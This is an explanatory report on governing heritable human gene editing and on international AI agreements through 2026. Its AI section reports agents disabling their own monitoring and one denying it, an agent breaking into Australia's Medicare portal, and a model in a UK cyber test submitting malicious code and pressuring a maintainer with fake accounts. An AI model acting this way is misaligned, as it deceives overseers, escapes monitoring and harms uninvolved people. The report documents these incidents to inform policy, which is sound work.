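Scientists and governments made rules about altering human genes long before anyone could do it reliably. In November 2018 He Jiankui, who had ignored those rules, announced the birth of the first edited babies. The scandal led to expert reports and a new criminal law in China, but not to a global treaty.

### Self-restraint at Asilomar

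The pause that molecular biologists began in 1974 ended with a meeting in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. About 140 people attended, most of them scientists. They agreed to resume most experiments, with stricter precautions where the estimated danger was greater. Riskier work required a more secure laboratory and bacteria too weak to survive outside it. They postponed the most dangerous experiments. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, turned these precautions into guidelines, and a university that broke them could lose its grants.

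The agency relaxed the guidelines within a few years because the feared accidents had not happened and new experiments suggested that the risks were smaller than expected. Collingridge recommended early rules of this kind, which are easy to correct.

The organisers made agreement easier by leaving biological weapons and the genetic alteration of humans off the agenda. They also had a small field to persuade, and most of its laboratories depended on public money. Companies that want to edit embryos today rely on private investors, so no funding agency can restrain them in the same way.

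### The Oviedo Convention

The first binding international ban on heritable genetic changes came from the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union. Article 13 of its Oviedo Convention of 1997 allows doctors to change human genes only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, and only if they do not aim to change the genes of descendants. Hildt (2016), in *Human Germline Interventions*, cites it as an example of a broad consensus against such changes, at least in Western countries.

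The article does not mention any specific technique, so it already covered CRISPR-Cas9 when scientists first described it in 2012. This is the kind of general rule that Canfil recommends. Because the article refers to the doctor's aim, it does not forbid a cancer treatment that might accidentally alter a patient's sperm. After the 2018 scandal, the Council of Europe's bioethics committee re-examined the article and decided not to change its wording.

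The convention's main weakness is that many countries are not parties to it. Britain and Germany never signed. Britain thought the convention too strict on embryo research, while many Germans thought it gave too little protection to patients who cannot consent to research. Italy, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden signed but did not ratify. The United States, Canada, Japan and Australia took part in the drafting and could have joined, but none did. China, where the first edited children were born, is not a party either.

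Britain and Germany have not joined the convention, but both ban heritable editing under their own laws. The convention has no inspectors and leaves enforcement to its members. It is hard to say how many of the 29 countries that ratified it would have banned the practice anyway.

### Why the cloning treaty failed

In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Many people expected someone to try to clone a human being next. The Council of Europe responded with a protocol to the Oviedo Convention, which it opened for signature in January 1998, less than a year later. The protocol forbids creating a human being who is genetically identical to another, but lets each country decide what counts as a "human being", so states that disagreed about the status of embryos could all sign it.

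France and Germany proposed a worldwide treaty at the United Nations in August 2001 and suggested starting with reproductive cloning, which uses a cloned embryo to start a pregnancy. Almost every government wanted to ban that. But the United States, Costa Rica, Spain and others also wanted to ban research cloning, in which scientists take stem cells from a cloned embryo without starting a pregnancy. They argued that a treaty banning reproductive cloning alone would amount to approving the creation of human embryos in order to destroy them. Britain, China and Belgium wanted to let research cloning continue.

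Neither side would accept the other's text. In November 2003 the General Assembly's legal committee voted by 80 to 79 to postpone the question, and a year later the delegates gave up on a treaty. In March 2005 the Assembly adopted a declaration by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. In it, the Assembly called on states to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity", a phrase each side could interpret as it liked. Kaan and colleagues cite this declaration as a warning about global agreements.

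In December 2002, during the talks, a company linked to the Raëlians, a religious movement that believes extraterrestrials created humanity, claimed to have produced a cloned baby but never offered proof. The hoax frightened people but did not help the talks, because neither side changed its view of embryo research. It had more effect on domestic policy in some countries. *Human gene editing*, an article on Canadian policy, lists Dolly and the hoax as part of the background to Canada's 2004 law, which banned cloning and heritable genetic changes after a decade of debate.

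The United Nations talks on a human cloning treaty failed because governments could not agree on whether to ban cloning embryos for research, although they agreed that cloning to produce a child should be banned. A treaty on heritable editing would repeat this mistake if it banned editing embryos in the laboratory as well as edited pregnancies. The convention that Annas and colleagues proposed in 2002 avoids this by applying only to attempts to start a pregnancy.

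The failure may have done little harm. Nobody has credibly reported the birth of a cloned human in the two decades since, and dozens of countries have banned reproductive cloning on their own. But cloning fails so often in animals that most doctors would not have tried it, and few people wanted cloned children. More people might want heritable editing.

### He Jiankui's experiment

He Jiankui, a biophysicist at a university in Shenzhen, recruited couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not, and injected CRISPR-Cas9 into their embryos to disable a gene called CCR5. Most strains of HIV need the protein this gene makes to enter white blood cells. The few people who inherit two copies of the gene that lack the same 32 letters of DNA resist the most common strains. Twin girls, whom He called Lulu and Nana, were born in 2018, and a third edited child was born to another couple in 2019.

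Journalists revealed the project on 25 November 2018, and He defended it three days later at an international summit on genome editing in Hong Kong. Other scientists found serious faults in almost every part of it:

- The children did not need it. Clinics can already wash a man's sperm so that he does not pass on HIV.
- The edits did not reproduce the natural 32-letter deletion. They created new versions of the gene that nobody had tested, and one girl kept a normal copy, so she could probably still catch the virus.
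- He's own data suggested that the embryos were mosaic, meaning that their cells did not all carry the same edit. He transferred them anyway.
- The consent forms described the project as the development of an AIDS vaccine.
- A Chinese court found that his team had forged the ethics approval. It had also sent other men to take blood tests in place of the fathers, because Chinese rules barred people with HIV from fertility treatment.

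In December 2019 the court sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, about $430,000. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. China had no law against starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, only the guidelines that He had ignored, so prosecutors charged him with practising medicine illegally.

The Chinese legislature closed that gap. Since March 2021, anyone who implants an edited or cloned human embryo can go to prison, for up to seven years in the worst cases. A new civil code also requires researchers who work on human genes and embryos to respect health, ethics and the public interest. In 2024 the science ministry issued guidelines that again rule out clinical use.

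### Statements instead of a treaty

Scientists had discussed heritable editing for years before He Jiankui's announcement. The first international summit met in Washington in December 2015, and *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* puts attendance at more than 3,000 scientists from over 50 countries. Its committee opposed clinical use until scientists had settled the safety questions and society had reached a consensus. A 2017 report by the American academies was more permissive, suggesting that some uses against serious disease might one day be acceptable. *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?*, a review of statements from before the scandal, found that few other groups went that far and that most opposed heritable editing for the time being. He Jiankui took the academies' report as encouragement, which shows that cautious soft law can be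 misread.

After the scandal, experts disagreed about what should come next. The committee of the Hong Kong summit condemned He's work as irresponsible but also called for a defined path towards clinical trials. In March 2019 the American geneticist Eric Lander and 17 others from seven countries instead called in *Nature* for a moratorium on heritable editing. One of them was Paul Berg, who had led the Asilomar meeting in 1975. Each country would voluntarily promise not to allow heritable editing for a fixed period, perhaps five years. It could then permit a particular use if it gave public notice, took part in international consultation for about two years and found broad agreement among its own people. Each country would keep the right to decide for itself. The following month about sixty scientists, ethicists and biotechnology executives asked the American health secretary to support a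 binding global moratorium, but no such moratorium followed.

In July 2019 the head of the WHO asked regulators in every country not to allow further clinical work until experts had considered its implications. The request had some effect. Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist, had said in June that he planned to start pregnancies with edited embryos. In October the Russian health ministry called such work premature and endorsed the WHO's position, and Rebrikov is not known to have gone ahead.

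A WHO expert committee published a governance framework and a set of recommendations in July 2021. The framework explains which existing laws and institutions governments, funders and professional bodies could use, and works through scenarios such as clinics that sell unproven treatments. The committee also recommended a public registry of trials and a confidential way to report illegal or unsafe research, much as the international commission had proposed in 2020. It did not decide whether anyone should ever use heritable editing, and none of its advice is binding.

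The organisers of a third summit, in London in 2023, concluded that scientists had still not shown the technique to be safe and effective and that the policy debate was unfinished. Undark, an American science magazine, quotes their statement in *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026).

None of these bodies could make a treaty. National academies and summit committees can only advise. The WHO can sponsor treaties, but its member governments did not ask for one on genome editing, and from 2020 they were occupied with COVID-19. The experts also had no agreed proposal to give governments, because some wanted a permanent ban, others a pause, and others a path to clinical use.

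Another reason is that the harm stayed within one country. The scandal met several conditions that seem to make a treaty more likely after an incident, including a clear cause, an existing international institution and a ready proposal. But unlike the fallout from Chernobyl, the edited children did not endanger anyone abroad, so each government could respond with its own law, as China did. The outcome resembles that of Three Mile Island, which led to domestic reforms and voluntary international advice.

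### What the embryo experiments of 2026 found

He Jiankui used CRISPR-Cas9. Newer work uses base editors, which do not cut both strands of the DNA. In June 2026 a team led by the University of Cambridge (2026) used base editing to study NANOG, a gene that embryos need to develop.

The experiments that alarmed people most came from Dieter Egli's laboratory at Columbia University in New York. Egli's team edited PCSK9, a gene that affects cholesterol, and two genes involved in making haemoglobin, but did not start any pregnancies. Jerabek, Kim and colleagues (2026) described the results that June in a preprint, *Efficient base editing and development in human embryos without chromosomal alterations*. Some scientists worried that the United States was becoming more accepting of editing embryos to enhance them, according to Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries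 about the technology’s future uses*.

The team compared CRISPR-Cas9 and base editing at the same places in the genome. After CRISPR-Cas9, more than a third of their attempts to copy the target DNA produced nothing, a sign that large pieces or whole chromosomes might be missing. After base editing, all 124 samples from the PCSK9 experiments gave a copy of normal length. When the team injected the editor into fertilised eggs as a protein, 8 of 25 embryos reached the later stages of growth in the laboratory, compared with none of 19 when they injected RNA instructions for making the protein.

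But the edits were not uniform. In 77 cells from 13 embryos that had received the protein, 61% had the intended change in both copies of PCSK9, 23% in one copy and 16% in neither. Seven of the nine embryos that Jerabek and colleagues could check for mosaicism were mosaic. One reason is that a fertilised egg may already have copied its chromosomes when the editor enters it, which leaves four copies of the gene to change instead of two.

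Mosaicism is a serious problem for any clinic, because staff can safely remove only a few cells from an embryo for testing. Those cells may carry the right edit while the cells that will form the liver or brain do not. Testing every cell would destroy the embryo. Undark reports that the 2020 commission found it "difficult to envision" a way around this.

The preprint stated that base editing had not caused large deletions. Columbia University's *Study Shows Limits of “Precise” Gene Editing in Human Embryos* reports that the final paper, which *Nature* published on 9 September, did find large deletions, though much less often than with CRISPR-Cas9, and found that the editor also changed some unintended sites. Some experiments fully succeeded, with the edit in every cell of the embryo, but the team could not predict which embryos would turn out that way. Egli concluded that nobody can yet use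 the method safely to have a child, and hoped the study would discourage people from trying. Stepan Jerabek, the paper's first author, said in IOCB Prague's *A study in Nature sheds new light on DNA repair* (2026) that the team had wanted to understand how embryos repair DNA, not to develop a way of modifying them.

The New York Times (2026) had covered the preprint on 4 June, three months before the corrected findings appeared. A regulator writing safety rules that summer would have had reason to think large deletions were no longer a concern, whereas a ban on edited pregnancies would not have needed any change.

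### Companies and new calls for a pause

Several companies have been founded to edit embryos. Two of them, Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio, announced their plans in 2025 and have shut down because of money problems or internal conflict, according to a WIRED report republished by the Center for Genetics and Society. Bootstrap Bio had planned to begin human trials in 2026 or 2027 in Honduras, where it might have avoided American rules, according to a Bloomberg article excerpted by the Genetic Literacy Project. A founder of Manhattan Genomics has since started another company, Origin Genomics, which says it will work only in the United States.

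The best-funded company is Preventive, which has raised about $30 million, according to Business Standard (2025). It has looked at working in places such as the United Arab Emirates, but says it will not start human trials until it establishes that editing is safe.

It is unclear how such a company could make money from preventing disease alone. Undark describes a 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders, which estimated that couples certain to pass a disorder to every embryo would have fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States. India may have up to 200 such couples for the blood disorder beta thalassaemia, and sub-Saharan Africa may have thousands for sickle cell disease, but many of them could not afford fertility treatment.

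At a meeting in Berkeley in June 2025, Max Berry, a biologist and co-founder of the company Nucleostream, argued that heritable modification makes sense only for enhancement and said that most people in the room wanted smarter babies. He thought a well-funded group could implant edited embryos abroad within 12 to 24 months. His remarks support the Geneva Statement's warning that a rule allowing only medical uses would come under pressure. However, one speaker's opinion does not prove that the market will develop this way, and intelligence depends on so many genes that editing may not raise it.

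Industry organisations have tried to distance themselves from these plans. In May 2025 the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy, the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine called for a ten-year moratorium. They estimated it would take much more than a decade just to understand the risks. In *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies*, the Center for Genetics and Society, which opposes heritable editing, calls their statement a significant development because the groups represent major biotechnology companies and thousands of scientists. Such companies also have a commercial reason to object, since another scandal could damage public trust in treatments for existing patients.

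Smith and Hunt repeated the call in August 2026 and added conditions. They want the halt to last until there are robust legal and global governance frameworks and society has reached a consensus, so ten years would be a minimum. If governments had adopted the five-year pause that Lander and his co-signatories suggested in 2019, it would have ended in 2024.

That year, South Africa's research ethics council published guidelines with a section on heritable editing. Some bioethicists read the section as making South Africa the first country to permit the practice. The council withdrew it in 2025 and has said that neither the guidelines nor the country's health law authorises heritable editing as a therapy. According to Wits University, lawyers at the national dialogue in October 2026 still disagreed about whether the section of the health law that bans reproductive cloning also applies to editing.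 Citing a recent court ruling on sex selection, the legal scholar Donrich Thaldar argued that the constitution's protection of reproductive choice should cover heritable editing, so the state would have to justify any restriction. The meeting reached no decision. If South African courts accepted Thaldar's argument, a treaty with a total ban could conflict with the country's constitution.

In JAMA in 2026, Ross and Dawson called for credible international oversight, mainly in response to commercial pressure. Fertility companies already sell tests that they claim can rank embryos by likely height or intelligence, and Ross and Dawson fear that the same customers will encourage a move to editing. They think American limits on public funding for embryo research have made this more likely by leaving much of the work to private interests. According to *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable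 gene editing advances*, they want governments to put into practice the standards that American and British academies have already written. That would spare negotiators a new argument about the science, but it would not satisfy supporters of a permanent ban, because the standards allow for eventual clinical use.

### Seventy-five national bans

In 2020, the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and three co-authors published the most complete count of national rules, based on a survey of 106 countries. They looked at guidelines and treaties as well as laws, which partly explains why their total is higher than the Geneva Statement's.

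| Policy | Starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo | Editing embryos in the laboratory only |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 75 countries, 5 of them with possible exceptions | 23 |
| Explicitly permitted | 0 | 11 |
| Relevant documents, but no clear rule | 21 | 62 |
| No relevant documents found | 10 | 10 |

No later survey seems to have repeated this work on the same scale, but Wits University reported in November 2026 that still no country explicitly permits heritable editing in law.

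The bans differ greatly in strength. Canada makes it a crime to alter an embryo so that the change is "capable of being transmitted to descendants" (quoted in *Human germline genome editing is illegal in Canada*). The United States relies on a paragraph of about 100 words that Congress has added to its spending bills every year for about a decade. The paragraph stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial that involves edited embryos. In 2019 a congressional subcommittee left it out of its draft, and the full committee restored it. Before it closed, Manhattan Genomics said it was lobbying to change the rule.

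Because so many countries already have bans, a narrow treaty should be easier to agree on. Most governments could accept a ban on edited pregnancies without changing what their doctors may do, and no country has a legal industry to protect. A treaty would also make it harder for a later government to drop its ban quietly, as the United States could now do by leaving one paragraph out of a budget.

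Agreement on laboratory research is far less likely. Egli's experiments were legal in New York, but Canada's law appears to make the same work a crime. If negotiators tried to settle that difference too, they would probably repeat the argument that ended the cloning talks. *Heritable Genome Editing in a Global Context*, a report by Rosemann, Balen and colleagues, treats such differences in values as a central problem for international governance.

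A treaty is still needed despite the national bans, because many of them apply only within the country's borders. Clinics can easily get around such bans by working abroad, as one did with an earlier technique, mitochondrial replacement. In 2016 a New York fertility doctor, John Zhang, announced the birth of a boy after using the technique with a donor's egg. The American budget rule blocked the procedure at home, so his team had transferred the embryo in Mexico. Zhang said he chose Mexico because it had no rules. Britain, by contrast, licensed the same technique after years of review and monitors the children's health.

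A clinic that edits embryos could do what Zhang did. The five countries in Baylis's survey with possible exceptions to their bans include the United Arab Emirates, where Preventive has considered working. A ban among 75 or even 100 countries would not bind a country that wanted the business and did not join.

A treaty could reduce this problem by requiring each member to punish its own doctors and companies for what they do abroad. Members of the 1997 convention against bribing foreign officials already have a similar duty. Prosecutors would still need evidence from the country where the clinic operated, and checking on clinics is difficult even at home. He Jiankui's project became public so soon largely because journalists were already asking about it and he was planning to announce it.

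Punishing the parents would be a mistake. Parents who feared prosecution might hide how their child was conceived, and doctors would then lose the chance to detect and treat any harm from the editing.

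## AI: incidents and international agreements so far

As of December 2026, no treaty in force limited which AI systems a country or company may build. States had written two treaties devoted to AI, one on human rights and one to set up an organisation, but neither had enough ratifications to take effect. Their other global agreements on AI are not legally binding. AI agents, which are models that carry out computer tasks by themselves, have broken into a government data portal and submitted malicious code to a real software project.

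### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, which also produced the Oviedo Convention, opened a Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026), a study of the negotiations, reports that they took about two years and involved trade-offs to reach consensus.

The Council of Europe's AI convention (2024) requires each party to ensure that the use of AI is consistent with human rights and does not undermine democratic institutions. Parties must also provide for transparency, oversight and accountability. They choose their own measures and can adjust them to the likelihood and severity of harm. Under a later article, each party is to consider whether to ban or pause particular uses of AI, but the decision remains with that party.

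These duties apply directly to public authorities and to companies working for them. For other companies, each government must address the risks but may decide how, and declares its choice formally. Norway will apply the convention's principles to companies, while Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures", according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The European Union will rely mainly on its own AI Act of 2024, so the convention may change little for companies there.

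The convention has three exemptions. Parties do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, and it does not cover national defence. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) warns that unclear wording on scope could undermine the convention's aim, especially since private companies develop and deploy much of the technology. The research exemption matters most to people who fear superintelligence, because the danger they describe begins in training, and a company could train such a model without clearly coming under the convention.

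Twenty countries and the European Union have signed the Council of Europe's AI convention, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan. The European Union ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), but no country had done so by October. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, according to eucrim's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. The European Union is not a member state, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three.

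States could later add protocols with specific limits, as they did with the ozone convention. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* argues that the AI convention's value will depend on whether countries outside Europe ratify it.

### The organisation in Shanghai

Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement on 16 July 2026 to found the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier. The signatories included Russia, Brazil, ten African countries and twelve Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026).

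The agreement covers only civilian AI, according to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law. The organisation is meant to match members that need AI with members that can supply it, help members build expertise, align their technical standards and encourage open-source development. One of its stated purposes is to address the risks of AI, but none of its functions limits what a member may build.

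The organisation's council might adopt rules later. It decides by consensus or, if that fails, by two-thirds of the members present and voting. Two-thirds of all members must attend, so with 29 members as few as 14 votes could pass a decision. Magliveras thinks the organisation could eventually produce binding principles without a new treaty. A member that disliked them could leave on a year's notice.

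The agreement takes effect after three ratifications. China became the first country to approve it in November, and by then the organisation had 38 founding members, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). The low ratification threshold lets the organisation open quickly, but it might open with only three members, two of which could hold a valid meeting.

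The United States, every European Union country, Japan, South Korea and India stayed out of China's Shanghai organisation. *WAICO emerges* (Hárs, 2026) suggests that China founded its own organisation because governments disagree too much about AI for a universal one to be likely soon. Judging by its functions, it seems largely meant to spread the technology, as Dodge and Hochberg expect. Its members do not have to give up anything comparable to the nuclear weapons that most members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had to forgo in return for civilian help.

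### Summit declarations and UN bodies

In November 2023, at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries and the European Union declared that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The United States and China both signed. The signatories promised joint research on the risks but set no limits on AI.

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish the level of risk they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. This is stricter than anything governments have accepted, but each company sets its own level and judges whether its models have reached it.

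At the Paris summit in February 2025, about 60 countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned the summit against excessive regulation. The New Delhi summit of February 2026 also ended with a voluntary declaration. The most lasting result of these meetings may be the government institutes that test advanced models. Britain and the United States announced the first of these around the time of the Bletchley summit.

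The UN has set up two bodies on AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reviews the evidence, somewhat like the climate panel, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance lets every country discuss policy. The Dialogue first met in July 2026. Magliveras wrote in August 2026 that neither initiative can lead to binding law and that nobody at the UN was discussing a treaty to regulate AI.

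Both UN bodies deal only with non-military AI. The Council of Europe's convention and the Shanghai agreement also leave out defence, so the main talks on binding rules for military AI are those on autonomous weapons.

### The autonomous weapons talks

Since 2014 governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the 1980 convention on inhumane conventional weapons, which also produced the ban on blinding lasers. The convention has 128 member states, according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The members decide by consensus, so a proposal passes only if none of them objects. This rule helps keep the major military powers in the talks because nobody can outvote them, but it also gives each of them a veto.

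A review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 with a set of elements that government experts had agreed in September. On the first day, Russia held up the meeting in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026).

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted the conference to open negotiations on a binding treaty and finish them within a year. More than 100 states supported a new law, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). The final session ran through the night until shortly before 5 a.m. on Saturday 21 November.

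*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" in the final document of the UN arms conference. The conference instead agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without saying whether it would be legally binding. *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the delegates have until 2028. *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (JURIST, 2026) also attributes the outcome to both American and Russian opposition.

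Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the decision a "significant achievement", though she acknowledged that the Secretary-General, António Guterres, had hoped for a binding deal this year. The new mandate goes slightly further than the previous one, from 2023, which covered only elements of an instrument. Campaigners were much more critical. Beatrice Fihn, founder of the advocacy group Lex International, told the Associated Press that states were putting off the problem for two more years.

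Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could avoid the need for consensus by taking it to the UN General Assembly, which can adopt a text by vote. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty to regulate the arms trade, and within days the Assembly adopted the same text by a vote. In December 2024 the Assembly passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with Russia among the three. But a treaty adopted without consensus would not bind the states that refused to join, as the Mine Ban Treaty shows.

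States banned blinding lasers before armies came to rely on them. The war in Ukraine, however, has already made drones and AI-assisted targeting common, and both sides have seen their military value. Their use has strengthened the campaign for a treaty but also given armed forces more reason to resist one.

### The American position and talks with China

The United States signed the Council of Europe's convention in 2024, under President Biden, but the Trump administration opposes global regulation of AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI.

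The administration has been more willing to restrict frontier AI when it controls the restrictions itself. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary system that gives the government access to top models before their release. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

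American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, but the meeting produced no agreement. That November, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The point is important, but their statement is political, includes no way to verify compliance, and does not restrict AI development.

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty depends on these two governments, but neither has publicly accepted a limit on the size of training runs.

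### Bridgetown, the United Nations and Manchester

Three proposals appeared within about a week in late November 2026. The first came from a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados. The summit's call to action asked governments and companies to invest more in AI in poorer countries. Prime Minister Mia Mottley said participants had also urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The participants proposed that governments, companies and charities pay for regional pools of AI chips.

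These requests are politically linked. India and China joined the ozone treaty only after rich countries had agreed to pay for the switch to other chemicals. Countries with little advanced AI of their own may also want access to it before they agree to restrict it.

At the close of the summit, Guterres called on states to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. He also wanted countries to share information about serious incidents and near misses. The next day he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for frontier AI and common ways to evaluate and verify its risks, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports. He asked for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons but did not say that the wider framework should be binding. His term ends on 31 December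 2026, so his successor will have to pursue the framework.

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, made the third proposal on 30 November. The UK Prime Minister's Office writes in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026) that Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles to come before a British law on AI.

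The G20 includes the United States, China, Russia and India, so it has the right members for an agreement on frontier AI. But it usually works by consensus and issues declarations instead of treaties. A Manchester Compact would therefore probably be soft law, at least at first.

In September 2025, more than 200 scientists, former politicians and other public figures asked governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. With less than a month left, governments had not done so.

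Guterres and Burnham both want governments to know more about incidents. This may be the easiest part of their proposals to achieve, because a duty to report is much less burdensome than a limit on development. After Chernobyl, states agreed first on warnings and emergency aid.

### How companies and governments responded to the incidents of 2026

By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its agents misbehaved, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). OpenAI then described two more in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the systems that monitored them. One agent falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

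The public learned of these cases because the company disclosed them. No global agreement determines which cases an AI company must report, to whom, or how soon. The European Union's AI Act does require developers of the most capable models on the EU market to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

In June an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government did not find out until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The government plans to impose six safety duties on frontier AI companies, with a regulator that could issue large penalties. It has set no date for the legislation, according to EconoTimes.

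The Medicare breach did far less harm than Chernobyl, but in both cases the source was outside the affected country, and that country's government learned of the problem late. Australia's government found out after about three months. The 1986 warning treaty requires states to report what they know, but with AI, the company may be the only one that knows. A similar treaty for AI would therefore also have to require each state to make its companies report to the government.

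The third incident happened in July 2026, when the UK government's AI Security Institute was testing the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

It then replayed the scenario and described the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Telling the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make it attack less often. Anthropic's own study, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Both organisations published their findings, which lets other testers avoid the same mistake. But the incident shows that a network of institutes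 like the one Scholefield and colleagues propose would need safety rules for its own tests.

The responses to all three incidents were therefore voluntary or national. Burnham's and Guterres's proposals came afterwards and deal with incidents, so cases like these may have influenced them, but the timing alone does not prove that they did. None of the three incidents did enough damage to be a fair test of whether an AI disaster would lead to a treaty.

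### What kind of incident would lead to restraint?

In August 2026, advocates of an immediate halt to more powerful AI published a framework for judging whether an incident would act as a "warning shot", their term for a triggering incident that leads governments to restrain AI. It has eight criteria:

- The incident is likely to happen.
- It comes early enough for governments to act on it.
- People feel its effects strongly.
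- It happens over a short time, so that people do not get used to it gradually.
- It surprises people enough to change their minds.
- People believe that AI caused it.
- It turns people against further AI development, instead of making them want more AI for protection.
- A well-developed policy and people to argue for it are ready.

The last criterion depends more on preparation than on the incident, so the framework's scenario comparisons omit it. The table below applies the other seven to two of the framework's examples.

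| | AI-assisted cyberattack on infrastructure | Pandemic caused with the help of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | Yes | Plausible |
| Early enough | Probably | Doubtful |
| Strongly felt | Yes, if an essential service stops | Yes |
| Sudden | Uncertain | Yes |
| Surprising | Only if unusually severe | Yes |
| Blamed on AI | Probably | Difficult to establish |
| Turns people against AI development | Doubtful | Doubtful |

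Cyberattacks disrupted infrastructure before capable AI agents existed. In 2015 an attack cut off electricity to about 230,000 people in Ukraine for a few hours, but it drew little lasting attention outside the security profession. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, a major American fuel supplier, and the company stopped pumping as a precaution. Drivers queued for petrol, and the White House became involved. The Ukrainian attack was technically more advanced, but the American one got far more attention because it disrupted daily life in a large, rich country.

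If AI agents did most of the work in such an attack, investigators might find evidence of this in its speed or in the AI company's records. Anthropic found the 2025 spying campaign, which used Claude Code, on its own service. However, the obvious response would be to buy AI tools for defence. If a rival government was behind the attack, people might also blame that government instead of the technology, as Dodge and Hochberg did after the spying campaign.

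A pandemic would be far more frightening, but its origin could be as hard to settle as that of COVID-19. Even if scientists proved that somebody had made the virus deliberately, they would still have to show that AI had helped substantially. The virus itself might contain no sign of AI's involvement. The person responsible could have spread the work over several accounts, or used a model on a private computer, which would leave no company records.

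Doctors would probably use AI to design vaccines and treatments during the same pandemic, so the public might see AI as part of the cure. Governments would also be busy with the disease while companies continued to develop more powerful models. By the time governments turned to AI, it might be too late for the kind of limit the framework proposes.

They conclude that there may never be an incident that leads to an adequate response, and that governments should therefore act now. They had already reached the second conclusion for other reasons, and they have not tested their criteria systematically on past technologies. Some past cases suggest that not every criterion is necessary. Nobody could see or feel the ozone hole, yet proof of its cause led states to phase out CFCs. Chernobyl led to two treaties, even though most governments that used nuclear power continued to do so. Opposition to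 a technology may be necessary for an agreement to halt it, but not for an agreement to warn other states of accidents.

The framework also omits two of the five conditions drawn from earlier disasters, that the harm crosses borders and that the main governments' interests are aligned. These conditions matter for a treaty because an incident could turn one country firmly against AI and still leave its rivals unwilling to accept limits.

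### Smaller incidents and a common scale

Other people expect support for limits to grow through a series of smaller incidents. An early accident might lead to reporting rules, and if the reports revealed a pattern, governments might require outside tests. According to the framework, this could happen, but there probably isn't enough time.

Even if a single incident is unlikely to lead to restraint, one of many may do so. Suppose an incident must meet all seven criteria to lead to restraint, and has an independent 70% chance of meeting each. The chance that it leads to restraint is then 0.7⁷, or about 8%. With ten such incidents, the chance that at least one does is about 58%. These percentages are only illustrative, and the real chances would not be independent. People might get used to incidents, making each one less effective than the last, or repeated incidents might make it harder to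 dismiss any of them as an accident.

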